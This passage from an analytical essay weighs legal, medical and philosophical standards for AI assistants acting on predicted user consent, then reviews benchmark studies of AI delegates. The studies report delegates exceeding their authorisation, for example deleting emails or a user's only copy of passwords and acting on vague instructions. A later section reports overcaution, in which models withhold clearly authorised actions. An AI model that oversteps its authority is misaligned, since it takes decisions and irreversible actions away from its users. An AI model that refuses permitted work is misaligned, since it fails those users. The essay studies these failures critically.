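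Ten years later, in The Hamburg, Lord Kingsdown explained that the captain has authority to decide for the owners only because they have no means of expressing their wishes. A principal who is asleep or under anaesthetic can also be unable to express her wishes, so an assistant can be unable to consult her even if its message has already reached her phone.

But the assistant has to try to contact its user first. Alice's assistant predicted that she was asleep, when it could have called her. She had asked it to book a class at midnight, so she might have been awake, or quite willing to be woken. An assistant that predicts both that its user can't answer and that she would approve could be wrong about either. If it is 92% sure that she would approve and 90% sure that she can't answer, and the two are independent, it will be right about both only about 83% of the time. It can find out whether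 she can answer by trying to contact her.

The deadline for an answer should also depend on outside circumstances, rather than on how fast the software can act. If the airline will sell the seat at the same price until tomorrow evening, Ana has until then to answer, even if the software could book it in seconds. Likewise, the company whose head of engineering was asleep could presumably have waited until the next morning to release its fix.

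An agent shouldn't benefit from an emergency that better planning would have avoided. Alice's assistant knew when booking would open. It could have collected the details it needed that afternoon, or asked her before she went to bed what to do if the document was unavailable. The DCFR requires that the agent had no "reasonable opportunity" to discover the principal's wishes, and that phrase can be read to include these earlier chances. The same should apply to a provider that sends its assistant to work overnight but gives it no way to wake the user.

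## For which acts is a prediction never enough?

Under Swiss law, an agent needs special authority to agree to a settlement. Suppose the airline cancels Ana's flight to Lisbon overnight and offers her a seat on a later flight and a 150-euro voucher if she gives up any claim to compensation. The offer expires before she wakes up, and her assistant is 97% sure she would take it. The assistant would have a good case for accepting the seat alone, but giving up a claim in return for a voucher is a settlement, so the assistant would need special authority to accept this offer.

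Article 396 of the Swiss Code of Obligations starts with a broad rule. Unless the parties have defined the scope of a mandate, it depends on the nature of the business and includes the transactions needed to carry it out. But article 396(3) requires special authority for five kinds of act:

- agreeing to a settlement
- agreeing to arbitration
- taking on liability under a bill of exchange, a written order to pay that one holder can pass to another
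- selling or mortgaging land
- making gifts.

The Swiss government's English translation, *Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, gives the second item as "accept an arbitration award", which would happen at the end of an arbitration. The German text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Code of Obligations* refers instead to accepting an arbitral tribunal, so the agent needs special authority before the arbitration starts. The German wording is the better guide because the translation has no legal force.

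All five acts listed in Article 396 can cause the principal serious loss, and she may be unable to undo them, though the article gives no reason for the list. A settlement ends her claim, an arbitration agreement can keep her out of court, and a gift brings her nothing in return.

Article 397, the Swiss rule on departing from instructions, probably doesn't help the assistant. It covers how an agent conducts business already entrusted to it, and doesn't appear to give the agent the special authority that article 396 requires, even if the agent could safely assume Ana's approval. Ana could easily give that authority herself, because article 396 doesn't prescribe any form. Before going to bed she could write, "If they cancel, you can settle for anything over 100 euros."

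### Powers that the document must name

Similarly, section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for American states, lets an agent do certain things only if the power of attorney expressly authorizes them. A general grant of authority to do everything the principal could do isn't enough. According to the official comment, these acts put the principal's property and estate plan at risk, so authority for them can't be inferred from general words.

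Utah enacted its version in Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant*. The form in Texas Estates Code's *Section 752.052* has the principal initial each of these powers separately and includes a printed warning that they could let the agent significantly reduce her property or change who receives it when she dies.

The American list differs considerably from the Swiss one:

| Act | Swiss article 396(3) | Uniform Power of Attorney Act |
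|---|---|---|
| Making a gift | Special authority | Express grant |
| Settling a claim | Special authority | General authority is enough |
| Submitting an existing claim to arbitration | Special authority | General authority is enough |
| Selling or mortgaging land | Special authority | General authority is enough |
| Creating or revoking a trust | Not listed | Express grant |
| Changing who receives a benefit on the principal's death | Not listed | Express grant |

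Only gifts appear on both lists. People often sign powers of attorney so that a relative can manage their affairs if they become unable to, which may explain why the American list concentrates on inheritance. American courts may still find that an agent had no authority to agree to arbitration, as in *Yazedjian*, but they base this on their interpretation of what the principal said. A provider that wants its assistant to stop before this kind of act therefore can't use one list for every country.

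Suppose Ana is in a coma and her brother manages her money under a general power of attorney governed by the Act. She has given 50 euros to the same animal shelter every December for ten years. He may be almost certain that she would want to give again, but he can't make the gift unless the document mentions gifts. In ordinary agency law, a history of accepted purchases can authorize another one, but here ten years of donations don't give him that authority, even though Ana can't answer and a prediction is the best evidence of what she wants.

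Under the Act, even an agent with an express power to make gifts can't use it for its own benefit, unless the document provides otherwise or the agent is the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant. If Ana's provider held her power of attorney and had that power, the company still couldn't give itself her money unless the document also allowed that.

### Trading at a broker's discretion

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American brokers. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a broker may not use discretion in a customer's account until the customer has authorized "a stated individual or individuals" in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account frequently.

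The reviews are meant to catch trading that is excessive for the customer's finances. A broker who earns a commission on every trade makes money by trading more, even if the customer loses money, and so has an incentive to believe that the customer would approve of the next trade. Written authority doesn't remove this conflict of interest, so the firm must keep checking the trades.

The requirement for written authority has an exception for small choices. If a customer orders a definite amount of a particular security, the broker may choose the time and price, but ordinarily only until the end of that business day. A similar rule for travel would let Ana's assistant decide when to buy a ticket she had chosen, but not whether she should go to Lisbon.

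FINRA also lets silence count as consent in one narrow case. When money market funds merge, for example, a firm may move its customers' holdings to another fund if they don't object. The firm must first send them the new fund's prospectus and a letter comparing the fees and describing the investment objectives, then wait at least 30 days. Customers who stay silent have therefore at least had a chance to learn what will happen.

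These requirements needn't involve much paperwork. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-13* (2019) announced that firms could accept electronic signatures for discretionary accounts from May of that year. The rule's reference to a stated individual is a harder problem for an AI delegate, because the rule makes no obvious provision for naming software. The rule binds brokers and their firms, so it doesn't directly govern a program Ana runs herself to place orders in her own account.

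### Consent to the use of personal data

Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. A prediction can't meet this definition, because a company or its software makes it and Ana has indicated nothing. Recital 32, in the regulation's preamble, adds that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes aren't consent. This is stricter than American agency law, in which silence can sometimes be a manifestation.

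The definition protects people's control over who uses information about them and for what purpose. Suppose the airline's website asks to track Ana for advertising while her assistant is booking a flight. She usually clicks "accept all", so the assistant does the same. The click is an affirmative action, but it doesn't show what Ana wants this time. Under article 7(1), a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it, but the airline may not know whether a person or a program clicked.

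If Ana had told the assistant to refuse all optional tracking, it would be passing on a wish she had expressed. An instruction to accept everything is more doubtful. It might be neither specific nor informed, because she wouldn't know which companies would receive her data or what they would do with it.

Companies don't always need consent, which is one of six legal grounds in article 6. Another ground covers data that a company needs to perform a contract with the person, so the airline can use Ana's name to issue her ticket without asking for separate consent. But if the airline needs her consent for advertising, it can't substitute a prediction that she would have agreed.

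The same applies to her provider. An assistant could probably predict Ana's wishes better if it read her private messages, and the provider might predict that she would allow this. If the provider relies on consent, it has to ask her before it starts reading.

For health data, article 9 generally requires explicit consent or one of several listed exceptions. One exception allows processing necessary to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An emergency doctor could rely on it to look up an unconscious patient's allergies, but couldn't use it to avoid asking a patient who is able to answer.

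### Patients who can't decide

In medicine, too, it matters whether the person can decide. Doctors must ordinarily get consent from an adult who has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. A surgeon who is 99% sure that such a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. If the patient loses capacity, someone else usually has to decide for her, and in many countries the guiding principle is substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would have chosen.

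*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle into two parts. The first is that the surrogate, often a close relative, works out what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to. The second is the moral claim that the surrogate should make that decision, even if they would prefer another. An alternative standard is the patient's best interests, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever most promotes her overall well-being.

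*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that models a patient named Diego from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the model predicts otherwise, and the paper asks whose account should guide his care. The model might be right that his family would help him take his medication, but if Diego has capacity and refuses to let the clinic contact them, that prediction doesn't override his refusal.

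Bonagiri and colleagues take a similar view of software that acts in someone's name. In another of their examples, an AI version of a designer called Maya drafts her emails. They argue that it should not start accepting contractual commitments without separate authorization, even though it has learned to write and decide as she does.

Patients can also record their wishes before they lose capacity. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) recounts how the Quinlan and Cruzan cases helped secure American patients' right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. A written refusal, called an advance directive, is the patient's own decision. But most people never write one, and a directive may not cover what later happens to them.

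#### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by the same three researchers, had reviewed studies that gave patients and their surrogates the same hypothetical situations. The patients chose the treatment they would want, the surrogates tried to predict that choice, and each study compared their answers.

*Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), a post on the blog Pallimed, summarizes a review of 16 studies in which surrogates' predictions matched patients' preferences 68% of the time overall. Agreement ranged from about 58% to 70% across several types of situation. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those state law would have appointed by default.

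Relatives got nearly a third of the answers wrong. The studies asked patients about hypothetical situations, and they might have chosen differently in a real illness. Doctors still rely on surrogates because the patient can't answer and someone has to decide. If Ana was at her desk, her assistant couldn't defend a poor prediction on those grounds, because it could have asked her.

#### Replacing the relatives' guess with a model

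In 2014, Rid and Wendler formally proposed a statistical tool called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatments they would want in various situations. They would also collect details such as age, gender, education, religion, general attitudes and relevant experiences. A model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want.

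*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the objection that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values, not correlations with her race, age or income. Even an accurate guess based on such correlations may fail to treat her as an individual.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version called the P4. They proposed fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on material about one patient, such as her emails, medical records, past treatment decisions, or answers to questionnaires she completed while she had capacity. Relatives could also contribute what they knew about her.

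Their motivating case is S, a 26-year-old woman left in a persistent vegetative state after her heart stops. She has no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A population model might predict that she would refuse it because most women like her would, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

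Earp and colleagues describe human surrogates as only slightly better than chance, which makes the case for a new tool look somewhat stronger than it is. If each question has two possible answers, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so 68% is a clear improvement. Their description fits the lower end of the range better.

#### Objections and replies

Critics of the original predictor argued that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors don't demand this of relatives. If a daughter reports a wish her father expressed last week, doctors can act on it even if she doesn't know his reasons. This is a good reply, but the daughter is passing on something her father said, whereas a model that infers his wishes from his shopping history has no such statement to report.

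Mainz raised a different objection, that people may care how others work out their preferences. Someone might accept a prediction but hate that a hospital derived it from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people could choose in advance whether to use a P4 and which sources it may draw on. This reply works because it relies on asking people while they can still answer. For patients who never gave an answer, Earp and colleagues list several options, including going ahead with a relative's consent and not going ahead at all, but don't choose between them.

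A practical objection is that language models give inconsistent answers and are sensitive to a question's wording. In a later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that this is a real problem but think only experiments can show whether developers can overcome it. They had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

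Earp and colleagues report that Starke, Jox and others built a similar prototype with somewhat different machine-learning methods and described it in *NEJM AI*, with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the P4 as overly optimistic, so they had no obvious reason to favour the idea. But their result is less than three percentage points above the 68% for human surrogates. They also compared it with typical estimates from earlier research, which doesn't show that the prototype would predict more accurately than the same patients' relatives.

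Even with better experiments, nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions and, where possible, on people who are close to losing capacity. The provider doesn't need a substitute test for Ana because it can ask her the actual question.

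A P4 could also make a weak guess look much more certain than it is, leading doctors or relatives to give it too much weight. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to show how uncertain its predictions are. They also want relatives with legal authority to keep that authority, at least initially, and to decide what role the prediction should play. The prediction would then be evidence for the person making the decision and would have no authority of its own.

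Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite, propose using a P4 to draft an advance directive while the person can still approve or correct it. This avoids much of the difficulty because the final document would contain her own decisions, and the model would still save her some work.

### Does it matter what someone would have agreed to?

Philosophers disagree about whether hypothetical consent has any moral force. John Rawls defended principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

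Dworkin imagines that he owns a painting and doesn't know its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but nobody asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Even an accurate prediction of what he would have said on Monday gives the buyer no right to the painting.

The German and Swiss rules on departing from instructions avoid part of this problem because they require the agent to consider what the principal would say if she knew the facts. Someone who knew the painting's value wouldn't sell it for $100. But Dworkin's objection still applies to a well-informed prediction, because correctly predicting that someone would make a promise doesn't mean she has made it.

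He accepts that hypothetical agreement can point to some other reason for acting. If two poker players find that a card is missing, one might argue that the other would have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. The argument has some force, but only because abandoning the hand is fair. Similarly, the assistant's 92% estimate may be good evidence that the Lisbon ticket suits Ana. That is a reason to recommend the ticket, but it doesn't explain why the assistant should decide for her.

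David Enoch gives hypothetical consent a larger role in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over matters that are yours to decide, and non-alienation is living in a way that fits your deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give someone the final say, but it can matter to non-alienation, because what a person would agree to may reflect what she cares about most.

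This distinction explains medical practice well. S can no longer have a say in whether the feeding continues, but a prediction of what she would have chosen can help her family and doctors avoid a decision that conflicts with the values she lived by. If S could speak, relying on a prediction would take away her say for no good reason.

In the version where Ana said nothing and the assistant could have asked her, buying the ticket on a prediction denies her the final say over her own money and plans. It also serves her commitments no better than asking would, because she knows more about them than the assistant does and can correct its mistakes. Asking therefore serves both values and interrupts her only briefly. Enoch's argument supports the assistant far less than it supports S's surrogate.

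Ana's choice of plane fare probably doesn't express any deep commitment, and she may not care much about having the final say over small purchases. That is a good reason not to interrupt her about them, but it also weakens the case for relying on her hypothetical consent. If the choice has little to do with her commitments, matching her likely answer does little for non-alienation. The remaining benefit is mostly convenience, and she can have that by telling the assistant which small purchases it may make without asking.

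Hypothetical consent has a better use once Ana has given such an instruction. Suppose she has asked the assistant to book the flight, and the airline requires a meal choice. The assistant knows from years of restaurant bookings that she is a strict vegetarian. It can choose the vegetarian meal without asking, because the choice is part of the job she gave it and fits a commitment she clearly has.

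## How well do AI systems judge what their users would allow?

So far, we have assumed that the assistant's 92% in the Lisbon example is accurate. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems predict what people would permit, and how AI delegates behave when the limits of their permission are unclear. These are separate skills, because a delegate can predict a user's answer correctly and still act when it should have asked.

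### Predicting a user's answer

The most direct test of predicted consent concerns personal data. A delegate that books a flight has to decide which of the user's details to pass on, such as a date of birth or a passport number. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could choose from four answers: always share, share but ask me next time, don't share but ask me next time, and never share.

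The researchers then built a two-part predictor. A language model received the participant's age group, education and gender, their views on privacy and AI, and their earlier decisions. A second program looked for participants who had made similar choices, much as online shops do to recommend products, and passed its most confident suggestions to the language model. The researchers tested the predictor on questions they had held back.

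It got 85.1% of the decisions right. Participants had granted 92.8% of the requests it would have granted, which is close to the estimate in Ana's case.

The language model also gave a confidence score with each answer. When Wu and colleagues kept only the answers that scored at least 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but only 25.9% of the requests qualified. A delegate that used this threshold would have to ask its user about the other three quarters.

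Accuracy depended heavily on the participant's own history. The predictor was right 66.9% of the time without any of the participant's past decisions, and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four earlier queries. Participants had granted about 69% of the requests in the data, so a program that always guessed "yes" would have scored slightly higher than the predictor did without that history, though it would also have shared everything they wanted to keep private. An assistant that Ana installed this morning would therefore have little basis for a confident prediction about her.

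The predictor also worked much better for some people than for others. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of participants, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. One participant, for whom accuracy was 49.0%, was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about finance, shopping or social life. The researchers suspect that the model applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

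#### Agreeing and not wanting to be asked

Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers, leaving out the many answers in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. For travel-booking tools, participants allowed the assistant to share data in 78.0% of cases. This includes 32.6% in which they chose "always share" and 45.4% in which they said yes but wanted to be asked again next time.

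This gap matters for authority because even if a delegate correctly predicted that these users would say yes, they would still want it to ask in more than half of those cases.

Some of the participants' answers were also mistakes. The researchers deliberately included some data that the assistant didn't need, and when participants wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it nearly four times in five. A model that learns from such answers will predict that people agree to requests they might refuse if they understood them better. The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants weren't risking their real data.

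### Calibration

An estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. If an assistant is calibrated at 92%, users would accept 92% of the tickets it gives that score.

A program can be calibrated and still be unable to tell which requests a user would approve. Participants approved about 69% of the requests in Wu and colleagues' data, so a program that gave every request a 69% chance of approval would be calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to grant.

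Answers with confidence scores of at least 0.91 were right 94.4% of the time, which is encouraging. But when the researchers used the language model alone, without suggestions based on other participants, accuracy at a threshold of 0.90 was 89.9%, slightly lower than the scores implied. Both figures combine all answers above a threshold, so they don't show whether answers with a score of exactly 0.92 are right 92% of the time.

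#### One person and a thousand purchases

If an assistant's 92% scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 1,000 purchases it makes at that score without asking will be ones users would have refused. Those 80 may not be spread evenly. Suppose the assistant buys ten tickets for each of 100 travellers, of whom 92 would accept every ticket and eight would refuse every one. If it gives every purchase a score of 92%, it is perfectly calibrated for the group, but all 80 unwanted tickets go to the same eight people.

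Each of these travellers either would agree or would not. Ana may be told truthfully that the assistant is right 92% of the time and still be one of the eight in 100 it gets wrong.

She would struggle to check this herself. Suppose she has accepted ten flight purchases in a row. If each decision is independent and she would agree to 92% of purchases, a run of ten would happen about 43% of the time. If she would agree to only 80%, it would still happen about 11% of the time. Ten flights may be several years of travel, and she couldn't tell from them which rate is hers.

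A provider is better placed to test this. It could have the assistant ask users about a random sample of the purchases it would otherwise have made on its own, then compare their answers with its estimates. With 1,000 answers, the measured approval rate would usually be within about two percentage points of the true one. Users would have to read the questions, though, because automatic approvals would make the assistant look better than it is.

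Acting only above a threshold creates another problem. Suppose the assistant buys a ticket whenever it estimates a more than 90% chance that the user would approve, and its estimates are too high about as often as they are too low. Overestimates are more likely to cross the threshold, so users will refuse more of the purchases than the estimates suggest, even though the errors balance out across all the tickets the assistant considered.

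### Models of a particular person

Some researchers have tried to model individuals more fully with digital twins, which are models that use information about one person to answer as that person would. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which the twins drew on more than 500 survey answers from each participant. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real person's. A correlation of 0.20 explains 4% of the differences between people in a simple linear prediction. The twins did only modestly better than a language model that had no information about the individual.

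These figures aren't directly comparable with the 85.1% for data permissions, because the two projects measured different things. The permission result may be stronger partly because the predictor had data on the same person's earlier decisions of the same kind. If so, Ana's assistant could learn more from three of her earlier choices about conference flights than from a long questionnaire about her personality.

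Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a model could convince people that it was someone they knew. In their Personal Imitation Game, one player chats with two others and must work out which one is a particular friend or colleague. The researchers built a system to imitate one member of their own team, using ten years of that person's messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, players picked the system over one of the person's friends, who was also imitating that person. In another 20 rounds, players chose between the system and the real person, and they correctly chose the person in 13.

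With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Even a clear success would be weak evidence that a system can judge what its user would allow, because the players discussed topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. A system could write an email that sounds exactly like Ana and use it to accept a ticket she would have refused.

Some evidence also suggests that delegates fall back on a model's general habits when they speak for someone. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where AI delegates debated issues for their users. Some delegates wrote opinions from a stored memory of earlier conversations, while others first interviewed the user about the topic. The opinions written from memory were more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one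 debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

Similar opinions can still be accurate, and the comparison included only 33 opinions based on interviews. But longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive, so collecting more data may not solve the problem. Low and colleagues found that the opinions varied more when the delegate asked its user about the topic.

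Jarrett and colleagues set a different standard for digital representatives, under which a representative succeeds if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with the person present. This makes sense for collective decisions, where one representative's error may not change the result. But an assistant that spends Ana's money has to judge correctly what she would allow.

### When the user didn't ask for the action

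Pochampally's *DelegationBench* tests whether models recognise the limits of a request. Each of its 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models from five families, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged every scenario five times.

Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, each with two versions meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the assistant proposes to move a meeting in the user's calendar. In the first version, the user has said, "Move Project Sync to 3 PM." In the second, the user has only asked it to review the calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. The second request closely resembles Ana's "Find me a flight".

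There were 12 pairs for each of four features:

| Difference in the second version | Change in how often models chose to act, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user hadn't asked for the action | −78.3 to −100 |
| Nobody could undo the action | −16.7 to −63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 |
| Other people would see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

Every model was far less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action. The people who labelled the scenarios were more permissive about unrequested actions. They cast 80.6% of their votes for acting when the user had requested the action, and 52.8% when the user hadn't. A majority voted to act in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases.

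On this point the models' judgments were closer to agency law than the annotators' were, because a request to review a calendar doesn't ordinarily authorise anyone to change it. But the annotators were judging what a good assistant should do, and many users may be happy for an assistant to fix a small problem it finds.

The study also had only three annotators, all computer science students. They were unanimous on 79 of the 156 scenarios and had no majority on seven. The scenarios are synthetic, and each feature was tested with only three families of them. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about cost and reversibility also changed something else. Excluding those pairs lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes from 41.7 points to 12.0 and raised Claude Opus 4.8's to 100. The result for unrequested actions is therefore the most reliable of the four.

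Overall agreement with the annotators was a poor measure of judgement. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that searched for words suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it usually didn't respond to the detail that should have changed the decision.

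How Pochampally presented the choice also affected how often the models acted. Across five equivalent formats, one model's rate of acting varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by at most 4.2. If Ana's assistant ran on one of the less stable models, a small change in the provider's wording might lower the 92% figure considerably.

#### Judging and doing

In all of these tests, the models judged a proposed action. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for them to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question.

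All the models asked less often in these tasks, and some hardly asked at all. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but it asked the user something in only 4.2% of the tasks. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 40.0% and 6.7%.

The two settings differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Asking a model to judge a proposed purchase draws its attention to permission, while a model planning a trip may be focused on the trip. Whatever the reason, a provider can't use a questionnaire about hypothetical purchases to estimate how often its assistant will ask Ana.

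The models did much better when the rules were explicit. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled whether to act or ask. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The policies and cases were artificial and most were easy, but the result suggests that the main difficulty is working out what the user has left unsaid.

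### How often delegates overreach

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conduct on a larger scale in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They give the example of Emily, who asks an AI delegate to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It makes the suggestions but also archives some threads and deletes several messages. The deleted emails were only promotions, so the delegate may well have predicted her wishes correctly, but it still overreached because she had asked only for suggestions.

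The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which a delegate had gone beyond its instructions. For each task they specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions were off limits. In one task, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the delegate consult an online forum. The delegate may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

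Every task was run with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included an action the user hadn't authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in the same harness.

The delegates overstepped at almost the same rate overall with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). Their rates were also similar whether or not the action would cause direct harm. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so protecting against attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

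A simulated user answered whenever a delegate got in touch. Delegates that consulted this user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues didn't randomly assign delegates to ask or stay silent. More careful delegates may have been both more likely to ask and less likely to overreach.

The tasks come from cases in which something had already gone wrong, and the researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible so that they could observe them. The 19.2% figure therefore shows that overreach is common in such situations, even with recent models and a user who is ready to answer, but it doesn't estimate how often delegates overreach in daily life.

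#### Delegates that write and run software

Most of the other evidence comes from programming, where delegates have wide access to files and systems. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four products harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder. One folder contained two junk files, some project notes and the only copy of a set of passwords. A careful delegate would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products also deleted the passwords.

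Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios and found that between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs included an out-of-scope action, depending on the product and the model inside it. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. They attribute this difference mainly to how readily each product stops to ask before continuing. They ran the tests without the automated permission checks that some products offer, so the rates don't apply when those checks are on.

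The researchers also removed a passage stating what the user had consented to. In a small set of paired scenarios, this raised the rate of overreach in one configuration from 0.0% to 17.1%. When they also varied the other features of the scenarios, the average effect fell to 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of consent probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the situation. Their automatic scoring was somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer rejected about a quarter of its findings of overreach, and all of those were in one type of scenario.

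*SNARE* (2026), which builds scenarios specifically to bring out this behaviour, reports it in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unclear instructions. They wrote 69 kinds of task for people who run software systems, such as deleting an old version of a project, and 32 versions of the instruction for each. Some versions named the exact item, while others used phrases such as "the old one", which could refer to several things.

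Depending on the product and model, delegates crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Delegates that acted changed the wrong item in 9.6% of runs when the instruction named the target precisely and in 75.1% when the instruction was vaguest.

The possible damage barely affected how often the delegates acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to other people's systems and nobody could reverse it. Some delegates asked what the user meant, as English law would expect of a human agent with time to ask, but the rate ranged from 1.7% of runs for one configuration to 44.5% for another.

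Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts and tested mostly smaller models, so their rates don't necessarily apply to every current product. But the pattern is relevant to Ana's "next Friday", because a delegate that is missing a detail may fill in a plausible one and carry on, even when the mistake would be expensive.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

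### Holding back authorised work

A delegate can also fail by refusing to do what its user has clearly allowed. Serdar and Mertayak described 106 workplace cases in which a delegate was about to act, such as by sending a payment or changing a live system. They decided that 56 of the actions should go ahead and 50 should wait for a person, and tested 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings.

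The models wrongly held back 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of those that should not. They often erred when an action resembled a well-known scandal but the evidence showed that the risk had been resolved. In one scenario, a delegate is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that legal reviewers have called unlawful, and every model correctly stopped it. In a matching scenario, the delegate has a single notice to send, and separate checks have confirmed the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations wrongly stopped that notice.

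Serdar and Mertayak assigned the labels themselves. When they used the majority view of three other raters instead, the rate of wrongly held actions rose to 41.1%, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on their labels. But they acknowledge that they may have written harder scenarios for the actions that should go ahead.

Differences in the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the studies of overreach. Serdar and Mertayak gave the models enough evidence to establish that an action was permitted, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately left out information. Serdar and Mertayak's models also judged only a written description, without using tools. Pochampally's models were more cautious in that setting too. A provider that relied on such a test might conclude that its assistant was too cautious, adjust it to act more freely, and then find that it overstepped when it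 had real tools.

Too much caution can also harm Ana. Suppose she writes, "Buy the 340-euro non-refundable ticket," and the assistant waits for a second confirmation because non-refundable purchases look risky. If the fare goes up in the meantime, the assistant has failed her by not following a clear instruction.

### When is a delegate's belief reasonable?

A court that treated Ana's assistant like an agent would have to decide whether its belief about her wishes was reasonable. That would depend on more than accuracy. If the assistant could have asked Ana, it has little excuse for relying on a prediction, even if its predictions are far more accurate than the 68% measured for patients' relatives.

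Evidence of accuracy is most useful when her words already allow the purchase. In version (b), where she asked for a flight at a reasonable price, a provider could point to tests showing that users accept most of the fares its assistant chooses. Those tests would have to involve similar decisions, because success at predicting who will share a passport number is weak evidence of success at predicting who will accept a non-refundable ticket. They would also have to be run on the finished product, because the same model can behave very differently in two harnesses.

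It would also be hard to call an assistant's belief reasonable if its provider had good evidence that beliefs of that kind were usually wrong. A human clerk who knew that he often picked the wrong item when a request was vague couldn't reasonably rely on his first guess. If a provider's tests show that its assistant has the same weakness, then for vague requests the provider should make the assistant ask the user, or at least stop it from making expensive purchases.

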